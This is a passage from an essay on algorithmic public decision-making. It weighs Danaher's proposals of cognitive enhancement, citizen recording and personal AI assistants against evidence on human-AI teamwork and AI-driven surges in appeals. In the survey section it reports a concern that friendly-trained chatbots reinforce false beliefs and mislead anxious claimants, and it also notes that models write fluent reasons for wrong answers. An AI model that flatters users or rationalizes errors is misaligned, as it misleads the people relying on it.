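| Two standard deviations above average | 23 | 37 |
| One standard deviation above average | 159 | 215 |
| Average | 500 | 583 |
| One standard deviation below average | 841 | 887 |

If the law permits models that only 23 people in 1,000 can follow, giving everyone the drug adds 14 more people per 1,000. Requiring models to be one standard deviation easier would add 136 without the drug. The legal limit therefore has a larger effect than the drug, and the stricter it is, the less need there is for enhancement.

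If the limit lets agencies use any model the ablest people can understand, and those people also take the drug, agencies can move on to harder models. The number of people who can follow them would then fall back to 23 in 1,000. To prevent this, the law would have to set a fixed level of difficulty, perhaps by testing an explanation on ordinary citizens before an agency could use the model.

The accuracy lost under a strict limit would depend on the task. Rudin finds that the loss is often small for tables of meaningful facts. Where it is, a council could use a model that most people can follow, and enhancement would be unnecessary. But no available drug would let even the most able people fully trace why a language model included one fact in an asylum summary and left out another, so a strict limit would forbid the tool.

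Some models fall between these extremes. A statistician can explain them but most claimants cannot, and a simpler substitute would make noticeably more mistakes. Danaher's proposal fits these models best, but the statistician's advantage comes largely from having studied statistics. Danaher accepts that enhancement would not give people this knowledge and that governments would also have to teach the public how the systems work. Once they had done so, a drug might add very little. Most people also lack a reason to learn, as Chomanski points out, and a better memory would not give them one.

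Danaher feared that adequate technology might not arrive in time. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, the year Danaher's paper appeared, and ten years later the company's device is still experimental and helps paralysed people to use a computer. The common enhancement drugs are much older, but their average effects remain small. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* finds a stark gap between what people expect of such drugs and what they achieve, and attributes part of it to media phrases such as "brain steroid". A government that relied on the combined proposal today would therefore have only its legal part.

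### Coercion and fairness

If better drugs did arrive, people might feel obliged to take them. A witness who refused memory enhancement could face a charge of obstructing justice, or the disapproval of people who wanted the case solved. In his 2013 paper, Danaher replies with a definition of coercion from the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer. One person coerces another by credibly threatening to make her worse off unless she does something she would otherwise not have done. A robber who demands money at gunpoint does this, but a company that sells a cure to a dying patient does not, because the patient is no worse off than before the offer.

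Danaher thinks enhancement could narrow the existing gap in knowledge between experts and other people by helping others catch up. He would exempt people who refuse enhancement from punishment under laws on obstructing justice. He also argues that some coercion may be acceptable, since states already make children go to school and citizens serve on juries.

The comparison with a cure is weaker for algorithms because a welfare office chooses the model that its claimants cannot understand, whereas the drug company did not cause the patient's illness. If the office then told claimants that they could take a pill to follow its decisions, the offer would be much like Chomanski's public meeting reachable only by helicopter. The office would still owe an explanation to a claimant who declined the pill.

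Officials could come under more direct pressure. A manager who threatened to dismiss reviewers for refusing a stimulant would be coercing them by Danaher's definition. A manager who raised everyone's daily quota because half the team took stimulants might have the same effect without a threat. School is a weak precedent for either case, because lessons do not carry the medical risks of stimulants. In the exam experiment, methylphenidate affected the students' heart rate and blood pressure, and Sambeth and colleagues mention reports of abuse and psychosis.

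Two other critics, Chang and Buccafurni, feared that people who alter their minds for the sake of accurate verdicts would come to see themselves as cogs in a machine. Danaher answers that enhancement would also help them understand decisions and speak for themselves, which should increase their self-respect. This is convincing for a defendant who wants to follow her own trial, but less so for a clerk whose employer wants her to approve files faster.

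Whether enhancement would be fair depends mainly on who gets it. Danaher argues that surveillance and harsh interrogation are oppressive partly because they give officials an advantage over citizens, whereas enhancing everyone would reduce such advantages. But agencies can afford to enhance their own staff first, which would increase officials' advantage over claimants.

The drugs themselves might narrow some gaps in performance. According to *Pills or Push-Ups?*, modafinil seems to help weaker performers more than stronger ones, although it may impair flexible thinking. Bowman and colleagues' results give reason for caution about this kind of equality, since the differences between people shrank partly because the best performers got worse.

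Equal access would also be difficult for medical reasons. The trials that Roberts and colleagues combined enrolled people with no history of psychiatric or neurological disorders, most of them in their twenties, and the exam experiment excluded anyone with a physical or mental disorder. Many people who claim disability benefits would not have qualified for these studies. Even if a government offered the drugs free to every citizen, doctors might still have to advise against them for many of the people whom welfare algorithms affect most.

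## Personal AI assistants and watching the authorities

The last two options Danaher considers rely on ordinary technology. A claimant whose doctor advises against stimulants can still film an official with her phone or ask a chatbot to explain a letter. Recording devices were already common in 2016, but a capable personal assistant was still a prediction. People now use both every day, so there is some experience to check his objections against.

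### Recording the authorities

Surveillance means watching from above, as authorities do. The engineer Steve Mann calls watching from below "sousveillance", as when a citizen films a police officer. He and the writer David Brin want people to turn monitoring technology back on the elites who use it. Mann argues that a person treated unfairly by an office could then tell her story with "full documentary evidence rather than mere testimony". He thinks that recordings, together with freedom of information laws that open an office's internal rules to the public, could restore legitimacy to bureaucracies. Brin has proposed sousveillance as an answer to worries about algorithmic control.

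Danaher replies that recording devices only collect data, which people must still make sense of. If a woman recorded an investigator's visit to her home, the recording could prove that she told him she had lost her job, even if he left this out of his report, but it could not show why a program had given her claim a high risk score. Danaher thinks sousveillance might work if officials did all the reasoning themselves, because citizens could follow that reasoning and keep the officials honest. When the reasons lie in a set of interacting algorithms, he says, no amount of sousveillance can correct the imbalance.

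This is convincing for one person with one camera, but too strong for people who pool what they collect. If five hundred people whose claims were refused compared their letters, they might notice that a surprising number of them had common surnames, even if none of them understood the program. To be sure of the pattern, they would probably need a statistician, as well as letters from people whose claims had succeeded, who have little reason to join in.

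### An assistant for every citizen

Danaher next imagines that everyone has data-mining algorithms as well as cameras. Each person's private AI assistant would help her understand the other systems that affect her life, so she would not have to defer to experts. He has three objections to this idea.

One is his earlier point that data-mining mainly benefits whoever controls the data. The woman who lost her housing benefit over a stranger's wages could show the refusal letter to an assistant, which could explain the income limit and draft a request for her records. It could not tell her how the council had matched her to those wages or whether other people had the same problem. If the council then disclosed the employer's name, she would see the mistake at once. An assistant therefore makes rights of access more useful but does not replace them. If the council disclosed nothing, the assistant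 might suggest a plausible reason for the refusal, but it would be guessing about a model it had never examined.

Danaher also objects that most people cannot build an assistant, so they would depend on those who can, which brings back the threat of epistocracy. The Home Office's asylum tools run on a model made by OpenAI, so an applicant who asks ChatGPT about her refusal is using a product of the same company. If both tools miss the same detail for the same reason, ChatGPT gives her no independent check. But she can also ask another assistant or a charity. Dependence on a company that people can leave therefore seems less serious than dependence on an agency that they cannot leave and that can coerce them.

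His last objection, which he supports with evidence from chess, is that people may work best with a computer when they defer to it. If so, giving everyone an assistant could hasten the threat of algocracy, because people would receive its guidance without shaping their own lives.

### Chess and other tests of teamwork

Computers overtook the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but for some years a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Danaher wrote that these teams played the best chess in the world. The strongest players were not always the best team members, because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine.

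The example is out of date. Chess programs are now so strong that a grandmaster who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and take days over a move, but nearly all games between the leading players end in draws, so whatever the humans contribute seldom wins a game. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, which leaves little room for anyone to improve on a good program.

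This supports Danaher's objection in chess, where both members of a team have full information about the board. A benefit claimant, however, knows things that are not available to her assistant or the council's program, such as whether she has ever worked for a certain employer. The child protection staff who improved on a risk score also had private information of this kind, which the students who could not improve on one lacked.

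Chess is also only one task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations usually did better than people alone, but the loss arose because in many experiments the AI alone did better still. The Los Angeles caseworkers fit this pattern, since a nearly perfect chatbot helped them a great deal but they still failed to use much of what it offered.

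According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were most likely to succeed at creating content, such as text, and at tasks that people do better than AI. Presumably someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. When the AI was better alone, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Combinations also tended to produce losses in making decisions, which is what reviewers do. Writing an appeal is closer to the tasks that produced gains, so assistants may suit claimants better than officials.

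The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's assistants. As AI improves, people will outperform it at fewer tasks, and this evidence suggests that losses should then become more common. But newer results are mixed. In the 2026 study of default judgments, reviewers with an AI tool generally did better than the tool alone, although the tool beat unassisted reviewers on every requirement. The reviewers could check each recommendation against the plaintiff's papers, which many participants in laboratory experiments cannot do.

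### Whether an assistant can understand on someone's behalf

A defender of assistants might answer that the person and her assistant should count as one thinker. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that mental processes can extend beyond the brain. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address that he wrote in a notebook he always carries, and Inga, who remembers the address. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to say that she knew the address beforehand and he did not. Their argument draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role. If a notebook can hold part of Otto's memory, an assistant might supply part of a claimant's understanding.

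Danaher replies that the thesis is controversial, which makes it a poor foundation for a solution to a political problem. He also thinks that even if the thesis is true, people must consciously understand the reasons for public decisions to take part in them legitimately. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator gets the right answer without consciously following the steps, and he thinks the same would be true of someone who relies on an AI assistant.

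The calculator example supports less than he wants it to. A tenant who adds up her arrears on a calculator can still understand why she owes the money. To preserve that understanding, the assistant must leave her with a reason that she can state and dispute. If it tells her that the council counted wages from an employer in another town, she understands the decision as consciously as if a lawyer had told her. She doesn't gain that understanding when the assistant sends off an appeal she hasn't read.

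Clark and Chalmers stress that Otto automatically accepts what he finds in his notebook, much as people accept their own memories. That is reasonable for an address he wrote himself, but a claimant who accepted everything her AI assistant told her in this way would be showing automation bias. The more closely her assistant fits Clark and Chalmers's description of a part of the mind, the less she will check what it tells her.

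Conscious understanding may also be too strict a condition for participation. Many defendants do not follow their lawyers' arguments, and hardly anyone concludes that they took no part in their trials. But a lawyer owes duties to her client and the court, and can lose her licence. Carolino (2026), in *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings*, reports that the Australian tribunal for appeals against government decisions has warned legal representatives of regulatory action if they breach their professional obligations. Nobody can discipline a chatbot this way, so its user bears the risk of its mistakes.

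### What people do with their assistants

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a British survey of 3,287 people that the legal charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in winter 2025–26. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3 per cent had asked a chatbot about it. Seventy-seven people shared their conversations, in which they asked about their rights, had legal language put into plain English and got help with complaint letters. One person wanted a script for a phone call after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a property they had left months earlier. Many of the disputes concerned shops, landlords and employers rather than public bodies.

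Only 6 per cent of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes, though they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor. This is mildly reassuring about deference, since people who consult several sources can compare the answers. It does not show whether the chatbots' answers were good, and JUSTICE raises the concern that chatbots trained to be friendly make more mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. A frightened claimant who wants to hear that she will win may be especially easy to mislead.

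The survey gives some support to Danaher's worry about who would benefit. Chatbot users were younger than other people with disputes and more likely to be male and employed. Among 18- to 24-year-olds with a dispute, 26 per cent had used a chatbot, against 10 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. Welfare algorithms are more likely to affect older women without jobs, who are less likely to have asked a chatbot for help.

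### The load on courts, tribunals and ombudsmen

Writing an appeal used to take hours, which kept many people from trying. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly estimated that an assistant could have drafted and submitted a council tax appeal for about 12 pence. If enough people use assistants this way, reviewers will have more appeals to read. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

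Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 such surges in 11 jurisdictions. They included only cases that officials or a reputable outside source had linked to AI, and officials had made the link in 69 per cent of them. In nearly all cases, people used AI to write text and submitted it themselves. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

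Australia's Fair Work Commission deals with disputes between workers and employers. Its president has called AI the only reasonable explanation for its growing caseload (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026, *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*). The judge in charge of the Administrative Court in London suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026, *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*). By contrast, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* attributes a sharp rise in complaints about English councils to poor services and lost confidence, and does not mention AI.

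| Body | Caseload | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Work Commission, Australia | Just over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023; about 44,000 in 2024–25; 50,000 to 55,000 expected in 2025–26 | Tomlinson and Meers |
| Some German social courts | Up 55 per cent in 2025 | Schmitz and colleagues |
| Administrative Court, England and Wales | 2,953 applications for judicial review in 2024; 3,647 in 2025; 2,630 in the first half of 2026 | Guy and Tomlinson |
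| Ombudsman for English councils | 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, up 33 per cent; those about benefits and tax up 65 per cent | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman |

Rising figures alone cannot prove that AI is the cause. Schmitz and colleagues point out that some of the surges they report began before ChatGPT appeared, and Tomlinson and Meers think it is unclear where and how far AI is responsible. The British parliamentary ombudsman said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that AI makes the office more efficient but also increases demand. The same evidence mentions falling trust and pressure on public services. These explanations are compatible, because someone the council has ignored for months has a grievance, and an AI assistant makes it easier to act on.

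The American evidence is stronger. In most federal district courts, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party (excluding prisoners) stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Between 2019 and 2025, the number of these cases rose by 62 per cent, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3 per cent. The increase was largest in suits that require a lot of drafting, where one would expect a writing tool to matter most.

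Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints filed by self-represented people. Those whose style suggested AI cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others, and they were no more likely to win. These results suggest that a polished complaint gives a court little information about whether the case is good. They do not prove that AI makes complaints worse, because the people who filed the AI-style complaints were more often suing for the first time, and some probably had weak cases that they would once have dropped. The share of self-represented plaintiffs fell in social security and immigration cases, so in the United States the surge has not come from federal suits about benefits or visas.

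### More appeals and the same number of reviewers

In the earlier example of review on request, the program had wrongly decided 800 of the 2,000 cases, and reviewers prevented about 520 errors in 500 hours. Suppose assistants raise the number of requests to 6,000, of which the program has wrongly decided 1,400. In 1,500 hours, reviewers would correct 980 decisions and change 138 correct ones to wrong ones. More people would get what they are legally entitled to, but reviewers would prevent about half as many errors per hour.

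If the office still has 500 hours and reviews requests in the order they arrive, it can review a third of them. It would correct about 327 wrong decisions and make 46 correct ones wrong, so it would prevent fewer errors than when appealing was difficult. The result could be worse, because long letters take longer to read. According to CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, the British information regulator has complained that requests for official documents often misquote the law and need clarifying before anyone can answer them.

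The quickest remedy is to make applying harder again. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like these to work, but fees and compulsory appointments deter poor and vulnerable people most. A £50 fee, for example, would stop a claimant who can't pay the rent but would hardly affect a company that files appeals for a share of the winnings.

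Some governments knowingly tolerate complicated procedures because these keep people from claiming, and Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on past take-up. Some of what officials call a flood of requests may therefore come from people asking for money that Parliament has already promised them, and those requests should not be treated as a burden.

A better remedy is to learn from each appeal. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends turning private benefits into collective ones, so that one person's case saves the next person from having to bring their own. On mySociety's website for information requests, anyone can read the answers others have received. A council would do much the same by reopening every claim affected by its faulty linking rule, instead of waiting for each claimant's assistant to find the mistake.

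### Assistants for the officials who review

Governments also introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, for example to detect forged medical certificates. Similar tools could help reviewers catch a program's errors, but some forms of help look much more promising than others.

Explaining the program's recommendation seems to achieve little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a detectable difference to how well people and AI performed together. This fits the research Green reviewed. Explanations written by a language model might even do harm, since the model can write a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

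Checking decisions with a second program can help a great deal if the two programs make different mistakes. Suppose the earlier program, which gets 5,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, only chooses between paying and refusing, and a second program is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors. The two will give different answers in 9,500 cases, and the first will be wrong in half of them. By looking at only these cases, the earlier reviewers could reduce the errors from 5,000 to about 3,240, fewer than the 4,010 that remained when they reviewed the program's 10,000 least certain decisions.

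If the programs share four fifths of their errors, perhaps because both use the same faulty wage records, they will disagree about only 2,000 cases, and review will leave about 4,630 errors. In 4,000 of these, both programs give the same wrong answer. An official who knows that they agree will probably be even less willing to doubt the answer, although the agreement is little reason to trust it. Yorke's test gives a small example of this danger, since different setups of one model sometimes agreed with each other but not with the human coders. An office should therefore measure how often the two programs are wrong together before it buys the second one.

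Tools that direct a reviewer to the evidence, like the flags that Chohlas-Wood simulated for food benefits, avoid some of this difficulty because the reviewer can check the documents herself. The Law Gazette reports that a working group of the Administrative Justice Council, which oversees the British tribunal system, has recommended software that flags missing evidence and suggests the most suitable kind of hearing. Flagging a missing document is fairly safe, especially if the appellant learns of it while she can still send it. Suggesting the kind of hearing needs more care, because an appellant whose case the software sends to be decided from documents alone may lose her only chance to speak to someone.

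Problems can also arise when both sides use assistants. A claimant might tell her chatbot in two sentences that the wages belong to another woman. The chatbot turns this into a twelve-page appeal full of case law, and the tribunal's software reduces the appeal to a paragraph about procedural fairness. The person deciding the case may then never see the two sentences that should have settled it. A tribunal could guard against this by asking every appellant to state briefly, in her own words, which fact the office got wrong, and by requiring the person who decides to read that answer in full.
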